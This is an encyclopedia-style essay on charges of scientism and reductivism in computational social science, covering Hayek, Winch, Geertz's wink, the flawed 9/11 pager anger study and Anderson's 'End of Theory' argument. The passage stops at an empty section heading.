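# Scientism and Reductivism in Computational Social Science

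## What scientism, reductivism and interpretation mean in the study of society

Computational social science studies society with large digital datasets, machine learning, network analysis and simulation. It took shape in the 2000s, when phones, e-mail and websites began to leave records of what millions of people did. Its critics say that some practitioners treat its methods as the only scientific way to study people, and that this harms older research into what actions and customs mean to those involved. They call this attitude scientism and the accompanying picture of society reductive. People often use both words as insults, and do not always mean the same thing by them.

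A computational researcher who wanted to know whether two people in the same office are friends could collect their phone records, note how often they call each other and how often they are in the same place on a Saturday night, and compare the pattern with that of other pairs who have already said whether they are friends. This would give a probability that the two are friends. An ethnographer, who studies people by spending long periods among them, would ask what the two expect of each other, whether one could ask the other for money, and what people in that office mean by "friend". The two answers can conflict, because people who dislike each other may talk every evening about a failing project, and old friends may hardly ever call.

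*Life in the network* (Lazer, Pentland and colleagues, 2009), the manuscript of the field's founding article, suggested that researchers might infer "even cognitive relationships, such as friendship, from observed behavior". *Science* printed the article as "Computational Social Science", without that sentence. Lazer and colleagues pointed out that research on human interaction had relied mostly on asking people once about their relationships. E-mail, location data and name badges with sensors would give a second-by-second picture over long periods. Researchers could then ask which patterns of communication predict a productive team, or how influenza spreads through a population whose movements they can follow. Lazer and colleagues worried that companies and intelligence agencies would keep the data and the science to themselves. They did not say that other methods yield no knowledge, and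 they hoped for complementary explanations from different fields. But they promised information about the content of relationships as well as their structure, and interpretive researchers' objections begin with the claim about content.

*Computational social science*, a 2020 follow-up article, defines the field as the use of computational methods on complex, usually large-scale data about human behaviour, some of it simulated. "Behaviour" has a broad meaning here, as the article lists the coding of texts and images by human readers among the field's precursors. A definition that limited the field to logs of calls and movements would therefore be too narrow.

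### Scientism

The word "scientism" became common in English only in the middle of the twentieth century, probably in part because of the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientism* entry. His essay *Scientism and the Study of Society* (1942) came out in three parts between 1942 and 1944, and he later reprinted it with light revisions. In *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, Hayek (1952) used the term for the "slavish imitation of the method and language of Science" in fields where those habits of thought had not formed. He considered this attitude unscientific because it means choosing a method before looking at the subject. He also noticed that students of society had often copied what scientists believed they were doing, which was not necessarily what the scientists actually did.

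Hayek accepted the use of natural science to study contagion, heredity and nutrition, because these affect people regardless of what they think. His objection to scientism concerned the study of how people choose between courses of action. There, he held, things are what the acting people think they are, so to a student of society, a medicine is whatever people believe will cure them. He did not oppose mathematics, and in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974), he praised algebra for describing the general form of a pattern even when nobody knows the numbers that would fill it in.

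Philosophers have since distinguished several meanings of scientism. In *For and Against Scientism*, Mizrahi (2025) separates claims about knowledge, methods and what exists, each with a strong and a weak version. The strong claim about knowledge is that only science provides it, while the weak claim, which Mizrahi defends, is that scientific knowledge is the best kind, though historians and music theorists also know things, less well. He also objects to definitions that make scientism a mistake by definition, such as "*excessive* deference to science", because nobody could knowingly hold such a view or argue for it.

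That complaint is fair, but part of his positive case is less persuasive. Mizrahi appeals not only to the sciences' success at explanation and prediction but also to their output, since scientific fields publish more papers and collect more citations than the humanities do. Those totals depend at least as much on how large a discipline is and how its members write as on how good its knowledge is. He also notes that "science" in this debate usually includes psychology and sociology. The dispute over computational social science divides sociology itself, so a usable definition has to mention methods. Scientism, then, is the view that the methods of natural science, or methods that look like them, are the only or best route to knowledge, including knowledge of people.

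In *We Built Reality* (2020), the political scientist Jason Blakely accuses social science in particular of scientism, which he describes as "inflated, unwarranted confidence in the power of science" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Statistics as Storytelling*). Mizrahi rejects this kind of definition. The book's causal argument is more useful. In an interview, *Constructing the Self and Reality* (2020), Blakely observes that a sunflower stays the same whatever botanists say about it, whereas people take up theories about themselves and turn them into institutions and habits. He calls this a double-H effect, short for double hermeneutic (hermeneutics is the art of interpretation). If economists persuade people that every relationship is a trade, some people will start to trade in their relationships, and the theory will fit them better than it did before. The general term for people learning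 what others say about them and changing in response is reflexivity.

A reviewer in the magazine Comment accepted Blakely's argument but complained that most of the book's examples come from the political right, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Another difficulty is that two of the book's leading cases are failed forecasts, by the economists who denied that there was a housing bubble before 2008 and by the pollsters who expected Hillary Clinton to win in 2016. These failures do not show that someone who attended to meaning would have forecast better.

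Using scientific methods to study people is not, on its own, scientism under any of these definitions. An epidemiologist who uses phone locations to model influenza does not make, or need to make, any claim about what the journeys meant to the travellers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, esteem for science becomes scientism when someone uses it to exclude or demote other knowledge.

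The boundary can be hard to find in practice. *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (Crabtree, 2024) describes a case from research on how people use computers. A journal rejected an interview study of how practitioners think about risk in AI because, according to a reviewer, Crabtree and his colleagues had interviewed only five people, in two one-hour discussions. The study may have been thin, but asking for more people makes most sense if the aim is to estimate how common a view is, and Crabtree wanted to understand what the practitioners were doing when they dealt with risk. A reviewer who cannot see the difference between these aims comes close to scientism, even without holding a philosophical position.

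Some authors do make the exclusive claim openly. Benthall (2016), in *Philosophy of Computational Social Science*, argues that an algorithm resembles a formal proof because anyone who follows the same steps from the same starting point gets the same result. He says this gives the field "an objective validity that other social sciences do not have", and predicts that it will bring about an end of narrative in the social sciences. But reproducing a result does not establish what it measures. Two laboratories that run the same code on the same phone records will get the same number, and both may be wrong to call it a measure of friendship. Benthall's paper shows that the view the critics attack has real proponents, but it is one philosopher's programme for the field and much bolder than the founding statement.

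### Reductivism

Reductivism means treating a social phenomenon as nothing more than its measurable parts, such as recorded behaviour or the rules that individuals follow. Every study leaves things out, including interpretive ones, so omission alone does not make a study reductivist. A researcher can model a city as a set of commuting trips, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the city is nothing more than those trips. Critics also tend to treat several kinds of reduction as one, although a person could accept some and reject others.

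One kind of reduction replaces meanings with behaviour. Its classic form is behaviourism, the programme in psychology that admitted only observable stimuli and responses as evidence. Hayek answered that no behaviourist keeps to this rule. A consistent one could not study how people react to a red circle or a tune, because "red circle" is already a way of grouping things that the researcher and the subject share. He would have to study the effect of a certain wavelength on a certain point of the retina. Similarly, a log of calls and locations doesn't label anyone a friend; the researcher supplies that category, usually after asking some of the people. Keskinturk, who admits to a bias in the matter, argues in the blog post *We Need to Talk About Computational Social Science* that the field has revived behaviourism in a new form, because it values what researchers can measure at scale above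 what they ought to theorise.

Reductivism can also mean reducing groups to individuals. On this view, a market, a church or a norm is nothing more than the people in it and their dealings with one another, and explaining it means deriving it from them. Hayek sides with the reductivists here. He wanted social science to start from the attitudes of individuals and build upwards, and he listed the habit of treating "society" or "capitalism" as an object with its own laws among the symptoms of scientism. This makes him harder to quote against simulations made of individual agents. However, his individuals are people with beliefs that the researcher must understand, so they differ greatly from an agent that consists of two or three rules.

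Another reduction treats correlation as explanation. Hayek's example was the employment policy of the decades before 1974. Economists had good figures connecting total spending with total employment, and Hayek argued that they accepted this as the only causal connection that mattered because it was the only one they had figures for. He believed that the true cause of lasting unemployment was a distorted structure of relative prices and wages, which nobody could measure. Physicists, he said, measure what their theory tells them is important, while students of society often treat something as important because they can measure it.

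The warning is a good one, but in this example following it left readers with few ways to check Hayek's explanation. He did name a result that would refute it, a general rise in wages that led to no unemployment while the money supply stayed constant. But he conceded that no statistics could show how much actual prices differed from the ones that would clear the market.

### The interpretive case

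Interpretation is working out what an action, text or practice means to the people involved, in its setting. Reed's *Justifying Sociological Knowledge* traces the interpretive tradition in sociology to Max Weber, Georg Simmel and Wilhelm Dilthey, German thinkers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. McAllister's *Common sense and the difference between natural and human sciences* (2023) reconstructs Dilthey's argument as one about how a science identifies what it studies. On this reading, natural scientists can identify their phenomena from empirical data alone, so they are free to discard everyday concepts, as physicists did when they replaced the solid table of common experience with a mostly empty region containing electric charges. Students of mental life cannot discard everyday concepts, because they need them to identify what they are studying. Hayek gave the social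 example that nobody could tell in physical terms whether two men are bartering, playing a game or performing a religious ritual.

Weber turned this into a method. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921 and 1922, he defined sociology as a science that interprets social action and thereby explains its course and effects causally. He used the term Verstehen, German for "understanding", for explaining an action by grasping what it means to the person doing it. He distinguished two levels of Verstehen. At the first, we see a man swing an axe at a log and understand at once that he is chopping wood. At the second, we understand why he is doing it, which requires knowing whether he is earning a wage, stocking up on firewood, exercising or working off anger.

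Weber held that an interpretation of people's motives, however convincing, remains a hypothesis until the researcher has checked it against what people do, using statistics where they exist. He also held that sociology has not understood a statistical regularity until someone can connect it with an intelligible motive.

Peter Winch, a British philosopher, thought that this gave statistics too large a role. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) he argued that meaningful behaviour is governed by rules, and that a person follows a rule only if it is possible to get it wrong. A chemist uses the rules of chemistry to decide when two events count as the same. A student of society also has to consider the rules of the people under study, which already determine what counts as voting or praying. Someone who marks a slip of paper with no notion of elected government has not voted, even if the slip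 is counted. Winch concluded that a mistaken interpretation has to be corrected by a better one, which more statistics will not supply. He wrote that a person could know the probability of every word in Chinese without understanding Chinese or even realising that it was a language.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar argument about political science in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971). Political scientists wanted to build on what Taylor called brute data, observations that nobody could dispute by interpreting them differently, such as ballots cast or boxes ticked in a survey. They treated meanings as attitudes, which each respondent held separately and the researcher could add up. Taylor replied that some meanings are shared and cannot be broken down into individual attitudes. To negotiate, people need a shared idea of separate parties with their own interests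 who may or may not reach a deal. In a village that decides everything by finding a unanimous view, nobody can negotiate in this sense, whatever attitudes each villager reports. Taylor called such ideas intersubjective meanings and held that they make up the practice itself, so a tally of individual opinions presupposes them and cannot uncover them. If he is right, social scientists cannot reduce groups to individuals or meanings to behaviour.

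He accepted the awkward consequence that an interpreter can defend one reading only by appealing to other readings, and has no neutral procedure for convincing an opponent who does not see it.

The standard example of this position is a wink. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz took it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and made it famous in his essay "Thick Description" (1973). Two boys rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is signalling to a friend. The movements are identical, so a camera trained on the eyelids would record no difference. But the second boy has deliberately sent a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know, without anyone else noticing.

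Geertz then adds a third boy, who thinks the wink was clumsy and parodies it to amuse his friends. His eyelid moves as the others' did, but he is neither twitching nor winking. If he is unsure of his talent, he may practise at home in front of a mirror, in which case he is rehearsing rather than parodying. The original winker may have been pretending to wink so that onlookers would suspect a plot that did not exist. A thin description of any of these acts is that a boy contracted his right eyelid. A thick description includes the meanings that make the behaviour the act it is, for example, that this boy is rehearsing a parody of a friend's wink. Without the code there would be no wink to parody, and Geertz thought that studying culture meant studying such codes and the layers of meaning that people build on them.

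### The naturalist answer

Naturalists hold that the study of society should explain and test its explanations as the natural sciences do. Their best-known reply predates the work of Winch, Taylor and Geertz. In "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942), the German-born philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that historians and physicists explain events in the same way, by showing that general laws would lead one to expect them. He granted that historians often imagine themselves in the position of the people they write about, but said that this only suggests hypotheses and does not confirm them. A historian can feel certain he understands why a general retreated and be wrong. He may also be unable to empathize with a paranoid ruler and still explain the ruler's actions correctly from what psychologists know about paranoia. Empathy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for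 an explanation. The sociologist Duncan Watts has since raised a related objection to his own discipline.

This is right as a point about confirmation, and Weber had said much the same. It applies less to later interpretivists such as Winch and Geertz, who were not recommending that researchers imagine themselves into other people's minds. The code that makes a wink a wink is public, and the friend across the room can read it. Winch and Geertz's point is that researchers have to tell winks from twitches before they can test a generalisation about winks, and Hempel's account of testing begins only after that step. Interpretivists can still seek explanations, and Reed recommends studying people's reasons, the structures of meaning around them and the things they have made as a way to do so.

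A naturalist can answer that classifying a movement as a wink or a twitch is a hypothesis like any other. If the boy winked, he probably waited until his friend was looking, the friend probably responded, and the boy would probably admit it afterwards. A twitch happens whether or not anyone is watching. Geertz's camera fails because it records only the eyelid. A recording of the whole room over a whole term would be enough to separate most winks from most twitches, and a model trained on examples could do the sorting on its own, though people who know what a wink is would still have to supply the examples. The boy at the mirror would be a harder case, because what he is doing depends on something that happened elsewhere on another day. But that is a difference of degree, and the wink example alone does not show that more data would never be enough.

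### Three separate claims

The complaint against computational social science can therefore mean several things, some much stronger than others. The strongest is that computation *cannot* capture meaning. The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar wrote, in a line Reed quotes, that "meanings cannot be measured, only understood", and Winch's remark about Chinese suggests the same. A method that reliably told winks from parodies in a setting new to it would be strong evidence against this claim. A defender could still reply that sorting correctly is not understanding, but the argument would then be about the word "understand" and no longer about what researchers can find out.

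A more modest critic says that computation *usually* does not capture meaning, whether or not it could in principle. This is a claim about researchers' habits, such as which records they collect, whose categories they adopt, and how often they go back and ask the people concerned, so no single study can establish or refute it.

The third claim is about institutions: the success of computational work drives out interpretive work by changing what researchers ask, what funders pay for, what journals publish and what reviewers accept as evidence. This could happen even if computers handled meaning well, and it might not happen if they handled it badly, so long as ethnographers and historians kept their posts and their readers. Arguments about winks are therefore not evidence for or against the claim. A rejection like Crabtree's is relevant evidence, but it is a single case, and testing the claim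 requires figures on publications, grants and jobs over many years.

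## How conduct becomes data, and what is lost on the way

Whether computation usually misses meaning depends largely on how researchers get from an act to a published finding about it. Computational social scientists often work with digital trace data, the records that people leave when they use phones, websites and other systems. These records weren't made for research, so a researcher has to accept what the system kept, turn it into a variable, and treat the variable as a measure of something people did or felt. Each step loses part of the act, which the researcher replaces with an assumption.

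The standard cautionary example is a study of messages that Americans sent to pagers on 11 September 2001. Its main result was wrong, and another psychologist worked out why.

### From the act to the record

Suppose a woman in Manhattan pages her brother "Call me" on the morning of the attacks. He knows she works near the World Trade Center and never pages him during the day, so he understands that she is alive, frightened and wants to hear his voice. A week earlier, she might have sent the same message because she wanted to talk about lunch.

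*On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that "Call me" was among the most frequent pager messages that day. The record contains the time, the pager and the text of each message, but not how the two people were related, why one wrote to the other, or what happened next. Pagers showed only short messages, so anyone who received this one had to find a telephone, and if anyone cried, it was probably during the unrecorded call.

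Anyone who uses the messages to study emotion must therefore assume that what people sent to pagers is a fair sample of what they felt. Steven Neuberg, a psychologist at Arizona State University, doubted this when the study came out. He said in Pacific Standard's *An Emotional Timeline of Sept. 11, 2001* that pager users may be atypical, and that grief may make people less willing to page anyone.

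### From the record to a number

WikiLeaks published the pager messages in November 2009. Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff, psychologists at Mainz University, analysed them in a 2010 article in *Psychological Science*. The data included 573,000 records and 6.4 million words from more than 85,000 pagers (Mainz University, *Sadness, fear, anger*, 2010). The timeline ran from 6:45 in the morning, two hours before the first plane struck, to 12:44 that night (Association for Psychological Science, *Anger trumped terror on 9/11*). Back and his colleagues divided this period into five-minute blocks.

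They then used a word list, one of the oldest and simplest ways of turning text into numbers. The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) compares every word in a text with lists for different emotions and reports the percentage that match. "Crying" and "grief" count as sadness, "worried" and "fearful" as anxiety, "hate" and "annoyed" as anger. "I hate this waiting" and "I don't hate you" both score 25 per cent for anger, because one word in four is on the list. "Call me" scores zero for all three emotions, whatever the sender feels. The method assumes that a listed word expresses the same feeling wherever it occurs, and that people who have the feeling use the listed words.

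A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, without needing a list, and describes each document as a mixture of these groups. From the pager messages it might produce one group containing "reboot", "server" and "critical" and another containing "call", "home" and "safe", and "Server down, call home" would be a mixture of the two. The same word can belong to several groups, so "critical" could also appear in a group of words about hospitals. The program does not label the groups, so a researcher interprets them after the counting, by reading the words and deciding that one group concerns machines and another families.

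Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018; final version 2019) point out in *The Geometry of Culture* that topic models are readable because they set most of the links between words and topics to roughly zero. This makes them poor at measuring differences of degree, such as how masculine or how upper-class a word sounds. Word embeddings keep more of this information. An embedding gives each word a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, with words that occur in similar surroundings placed close together. "Doctor" and "lawyer" will be close if both often appear near "work" or "job", even if no text contains both. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

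Directions in the space also carry information. If one starts at "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", the nearest word is usually "queen". Embeddings rely on the assumption that words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. This works remarkably well, but older embeddings give each word a single position, so in a collection of texts that use "critical" in different senses, the word would land somewhere between "urgent" and "disparaging". Current language models largely remove that problem by computing a new position for every occurrence from the words around it. They still have only the text to work from, unless someone also supplies the setting.

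### From the number to a claim about people

Back and his colleagues found that sadness words stayed fairly level, while anxiety words jumped after particular events and then subsided. Anger words increased all day and reached almost ten times their starting level. The teaching page *Emotions in pagers after 9/11* quotes their conclusion that people "steadily became angrier". They even interpreted President Bush's two speeches as a vicarious release of people's anger, because the rise paused after each.

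Küfner went further in the university's press release, saying that the study gave "an initial idea of what was going on inside the people of America". The release linked the anger to later discrimination and the curtailing of civil rights. Küfner and the release thus treated the percentage of listed words in pager messages as the mood of a country and part of the explanation of its politics.

Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University who studies courage, downloaded the same messages to look for signs of it. LIWC reports totals, but she had opened the file in a spreadsheet, with one message per line, and soon noticed the same line again and again. It was a computer-generated request to reboot a particular machine in a particular cabinet, and it contained the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC lists as an anger word, as in "a critical remark".

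Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched the 280,074 text messages from the period and found 16,624 anger words. Of these, 5,974, or 35.9 per cent, were in nearly identical alerts to a single pager. The alerts began at 11:42 in the morning, and by half past three they were arriving at a steady 46 every five minutes. People sent fewer messages as the day went on, so the alerts' share of the total kept growing, reaching about a sixth of all messages in the last five minutes. Part of the evening rise in "anger" therefore came from the drop in other messages. *The emergence of emotions and pro-social and religious sentiments* (2011), another analysis of the same data, used absolute counts, which are not affected by a shrinking total but still do not distinguish server alerts from insults.

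When Pury removed the alerts, the correlation between time of day and anger words per message fell from .84 to .20. The average number of anger words per message doubled after the first attack, from .019 to .039, then stayed roughly level, with no significant further rise. Bit by Bit's *2.3.9 Dirty*, a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook on digital research, slightly overstates this by saying that the increase disappears completely. But some of the doubling may not reflect anger, because Pury removed one repeated message and did not report how many of the other 10,650 anger words expressed anger. A forwarded headline, for example, can contain a hostile word.

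The original team replied within four days. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, that they had not anticipated automatic messages of this kind, and that the messages had distorted the anger finding but not the sadness and anxiety findings. Their published reply was titled *Automatic or the people?* (2011).

The wrong result had been convincing. Neuberg, despite his doubts about the sample, explained that people grew angrier through the day as they learned more about the attackers' motives and the toll. His colleague Douglas Kenrick called the finding consistent with decades of laboratory research, and Pury said that it had made sense to her at first. This should worry interpretive researchers as well as computational ones, because a sensible account of people's thinking seemed to explain a curve that owed much of its shape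 to a server. Reading the messages exposed the mistake after imagining how Americans felt had failed to. Weber's rule that a convincing interpretation is still a hypothesis applies here.

Reading the messages can also mislead. The many "Call me" messages may have shown a fierce need to connect, as the Association for Psychological Science inferred, but people also sent that message to pagers on ordinary days. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick had asked in 2010 for a comparison with the messages of 10 September. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the "Call me" messages were about the attacks.

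### The case for interpreting traces

The best-known general statement of these problems is *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), by boyd and Crawford, who were both then at Microsoft Research. They made six "provocations": that big data changes what people count as knowledge, that its claims to objectivity are misleading, that more data is not always better data, that data loses meaning out of context, that accessible data is not automatically ethical to use, and that unequal access creates new divisions between researchers. They said that some significant work used large datasets, but objected to the belief that size removes the need for interpretation.

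Their argument about objectivity concerns data cleaning, when researchers decide which attributes to count and which to ignore. These decisions depend on the research question. An engineer studying how computer systems coped on 11 September would keep the reboot alerts and discard messages like "Call me". Salganik makes the same point about automated edits to Wikipedia, which are noise to someone studying human contributors but are what someone studying bots needs. He adds that no single technique guarantees clean data, and that the best protection against dirty data is to know how the data were created.

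On size, boyd and Crawford pointed out that counting Twitter accounts is not the same as counting people, because some people have several accounts, some share one, and programs run others. Twitter had said that 40 per cent of its active users signed in just to read, so a study of tweets missed them. Most researchers received only about a tenth or a hundredth of public tweets and did not know how the company had selected them. Because the platforms kept poor archives, researchers also tended to study recent events. These details are more than a decade old, but researchers still have to ask the same questions about any platform's data.

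Their discussion of context bears on whether phone records can reveal friendship. They distinguished the contacts people list in address books and on social network sites, the contacts that appear in people's messages and movements, and the personal networks that sociologists traditionally studied by asking and observing people. These can differ. For example, phone data may show that someone spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, even though that person doesn't care more about the colleagues.

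The data also leave out the audience a post was written for. According to boyd and Crawford, users rarely have researchers in mind when they post. They raised this mainly as an ethical matter. In their example, a Harvard-based group collected 1,700 students' Facebook profiles without the students' knowledge and released them in supposedly anonymous form, and other researchers then partly de-anonymized the data. But the missing audience also affects measurement. Someone who posts "Best day of my life" after missing a flight expects friends to know about the flight, while a researcher who has only the post may record happiness.

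The article argues by example and does not estimate how often such mistakes occur. A later dispute about Wikipedia is better evidence that interpretation can change a quantitative result. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), by Tsvetkova and colleagues, counted the times one bot undid another's edit, treated these reversals as conflict, and found a great deal of it. In the same year, Geiger and Halfaker, who knew the Wikipedia community well, looked at what the bots were for. One bot, for example, marks an article as having no links to other pages, and when someone adds a link, another bot removes the mark as routine maintenance. After sorting the reversals by purpose, they concluded that only about 1 per cent could count as conflict.

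Geiger and Halfaker also used computation, but they found out what a reversal was before they counted it, much as Winch would have advised. Lindgren (2019), in *Hacking Social Science for the Age of Datafication*, argues for combining computation with interpretation in this way and sees no conflict between data science and Weber's interpretive sociology. He says that every stage in producing a large dataset already involves human judgement, so researchers may as well use social theory to help them make those judgements.

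### Checking the numbers against people

Computational researchers can address much of this well by testing their measures. Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, a guide for political scientists, valued automated methods for making large collections of text affordable to study, but called them "no substitute for careful thought". The usual test is to have people read a sample, or rate the same things, and see whether the program agrees. If Back and his colleagues had read a few hundred of the messages that scored as angry, they would almost certainly have found the reboot alerts.

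The Geometry of Culture took this approach to associations with gender, class and race. Kozlowski and his co-authors built a gender direction by averaging the differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she", and measured where other words fell along it. In 2016 and 2017 they asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including foods, sports, jobs and first names. One question was how masculine a steak is, from 0 to 100. In an embedding trained on 100 billion words of news, the items' positions along the gender direction correlated with the gender ratings at .88.

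Correlations were lower for the other two dimensions. Across four embeddings they ranged from .40 to .60 for class and from .17 to .70 for race, and the lowest came from the embedding trained on digitised books. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so the news embedding matched about three quarters of the variation in the gender ratings, and the book embedding about 3 per cent of the variation in the race ratings. A researcher who had validated only the gender direction and trusted the rest would have been badly misled.

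The method recovers associations, and Kozlowski and colleagues are careful about this. Their embedding placed techno music towards the white end of the race dimension, although historians trace its origins to Black artists in Detroit. The survey respondents made the same mistake, so the embedding accurately captured what people associate with techno, even though it misplaced the music's origins. Recovering this from text alone is still a success for computation, because a shared association is a kind of meaning. It is thinner than what Geertz wanted, since we can learn from it that steak sounds masculine but not what a man is doing when he orders one in front of his father-in-law.

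*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) extended the test to language models. It compared the positions of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans, and found correlations from about .3 to .7. These are no higher than the earlier figures for gender, but they don't indicate a decline, because the scales and words were different and the study used only the model's first layer. The researchers had dropped some scales, including liberal–conservative, because the variance was too high for a robust estimate. That is statistically reasonable, but it left out a scale on which an average is probably least informative about what a word means to any particular person.

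Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, did something similar with a questionnaire about human values. Their embeddings used only the wording of the items and accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in how similar the value dimensions are in human data. That is impressive for a method that surveyed no one, but it leaves almost half the variation unexplained.

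### A noisy pager or a general fault?

The pager error was fixable. One person with a spreadsheet found it within a year, and a current language model shown the full message would easily identify it as a server alert. The case is therefore weak evidence for the claim that computation *cannot* capture meaning. But cleaning the data did not address Neuberg's worry about who used pagers and who was too upset to send a message. The recorded words cannot settle that, so researchers would have to ask people or find other records.

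The stronger evidence for a general problem is that researchers rarely report checks that would catch such errors. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 influential papers from leading language-technology conferences that proposed measures of abstract social concepts. Eleven fully documented that their measure was reliable. Only one fully established that its measure agreed with an independent measure of the same thing, while twelve offered partial evidence. None fully ruled out that the score reflected something else, such as topic or style. The sample is small and comes from one part of the field. The ratings were also coarse, and Li and colleagues recommend independent double-coding in future. But Deen Freelon found much the same in a 2014 review of highly cited studies of online behaviour. These studies commonly treated retweets, links and follows as influence,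 trust or credibility, and seldom gave evidence for doing so.

Li and colleagues explain the problem with geometry. Suppose a researcher measures a paper's originality by its distance from earlier papers in an embedding, and the embedding has separate parts for ideas and topic. The squared distance between two papers is then the squared difference in ideas plus the squared difference in topic. If they differ by 1 in ideas and by 3 in topic, the squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10, and topic accounts for nine tenths of the measured originality. In a real embedding the two parts are mixed, so it is even harder to tell what produced a high score.

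Their own worked example, a detector of gratitude in online comments, has a difficulty, though. Topic predicted 78 per cent of the variation in its scores, which they treat as a warning sign. But they measured topic from word frequencies, including that of "thanks", which people use to express gratitude, so it is unclear that this part of the score is contamination. The 2025 study of language models had a similar result. When a transformation forced the directions in the embedding apart, agreement with human ratings fell by about a fifth, apparently because people do connect softness with kindness. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) describes the biases in embeddings as "not separate from cultural meaning", while warning that they can distort its measurement. Which associations belong to a concept and which distort its measurement is a question about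 meaning, and researchers have to answer it before a statistical test can help them.

One comment that the detector wrongly scored as grateful began "Yeah thank you you ungrateful". The detector used sentence embeddings, a much newer method than LIWC, but made nearly the same mistake as the word list did with "critical". A human reader would have caught both mistakes, but researchers who work with millions of messages have to decide to read some of them.

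## The argument that correlation is enough

Reading people's messages is useful only if it matters what they meant, and *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) argues that it no longer does. Chris Anderson was the editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, and critics still treat his short essay as the standard statement of the view that enough data makes explanation unnecessary. Critics often have to infer scientism from what a researcher leaves out, but Anderson openly advocates the view they attack and lists sociology among the things science can discard.

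### From Google to the end of theory

The essay begins with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Anderson thinks that scientists put up with wrong models because they had nothing better, and that companies with petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data no longer have to. His example is Google, which ranks a web page by the links that lead to it, without analysing what the page says. Google also translates between languages without "knowing" them, so with enough text it could translate Klingon into Farsi as easily as French into German. It matches advertisements to pages with no theory of advertising.

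His example from science is the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA in bulk from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms. Venter could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived, but for each one he had a sequence unlike any other in the database.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every scientific model simplifies, so every model is partly false.
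2. Scientists have needed models because a correlation on its own might be a coincidence.
3. With enough data, algorithms find patterns that are reliable enough to use, and nobody has to know why they hold.
4. This has worked in search, translation, advertising and biology, and it will work for human behaviour too.
5. Scientists, including those who study people, can therefore stop looking for models and causes.

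Anderson asks, "Who knows why people do what they do?" and answers that what matters is that they do it and we can measure it. He thus replaces meanings with behaviour and explanation with correlation. His scientism is unusual because he believes the scientific method is becoming obsolete. But he still makes an exclusive claim about method, since he wants data and applied mathematics to replace "every other tool that might be brought to bear".

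Anderson credits Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with an update of Box's maxim: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." Before publication, a fact-checker had asked him about a similar sentence, and he had answered that he had quoted Box's original. His point had been that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer may as well learn one quickly from data rather than have a person work one out laboriously. Norvig also reports that when he met Anderson later that summer, Anderson told him, "I was going for a reaction."

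If that is right, the view's best-known advocate did not hold it. Others have defended something close to it. Five years after the essay, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier argued that abundant data makes sampling obsolete, according to *Big Data and the Little Big Bang*. But *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a 2024 critique, argues that the ideal of a theory-free science "rarely receives explicit argumentative support" and is easiest to see in how scientists describe their methods. This makes it hard to tell how many researchers believe it, since someone who calls a result "data-driven" may only mean that a computer fitted the model.

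### Choices in the data and the models

Before a computer can find patterns in data, someone has to decide which data to keep. The physicist Sean Carroll gave an example from his field in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008). The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce 10 petabytes of data per second but store only about 15 petabytes per year, so a year's records would equal about a second and a half of output. A "trigger" immediately selects which collisions to keep, and physicists can design one only if they have some idea which collisions would be interesting.

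Designing the algorithms also involves choices. Norvig says that every example in the talk Anderson cited involved a model based on a theory. A program can learn from data to correct spelling, without linguists' rules, but its designers assume that each word depends on the few before it, that the language stays the same over time, and that people make small errors more often than large ones.

The blog post *Chris Anderson* (2008) called the essay foolish and left the detailed answer to Fernando Pereira, an expert on machine learning. Pereira argued that an algorithm without well-chosen constraints would only memorise its data. Suppose a program has the age, job and vote of 10,000 people. A list of who voted for whom fits these records perfectly but cannot predict how anyone else will vote. To do that, the program needs an assumption, such as that people with similar ages and jobs tend to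 vote alike.

Venter's work also depended on theory. To count an unfamiliar sequence as a new species, a biologist has to decide how much sequences can differ within one species. Anderson adds that Venter could guess some of his organisms shared an ancestor with known ones, but this guess relies on the theory of evolution.

These replies refute the claim that science can do without models, but they are a weaker defense of sociology. A defender of Anderson could accept all of them and still deny that anyone needs to know why people misspell words. Under the 2024 critique's definition, theory includes any prior commitment about the nature of the thing under study, so the assumption about small slips would be a theory of how people type. But that theory is very thin, and Google did not need ethnographers to arrive at it. Anderson's remaining claim is that thin assumptions and a great deal of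 data are enough, and that an account of people's reasons would add nothing.

### Correlations that arise by chance

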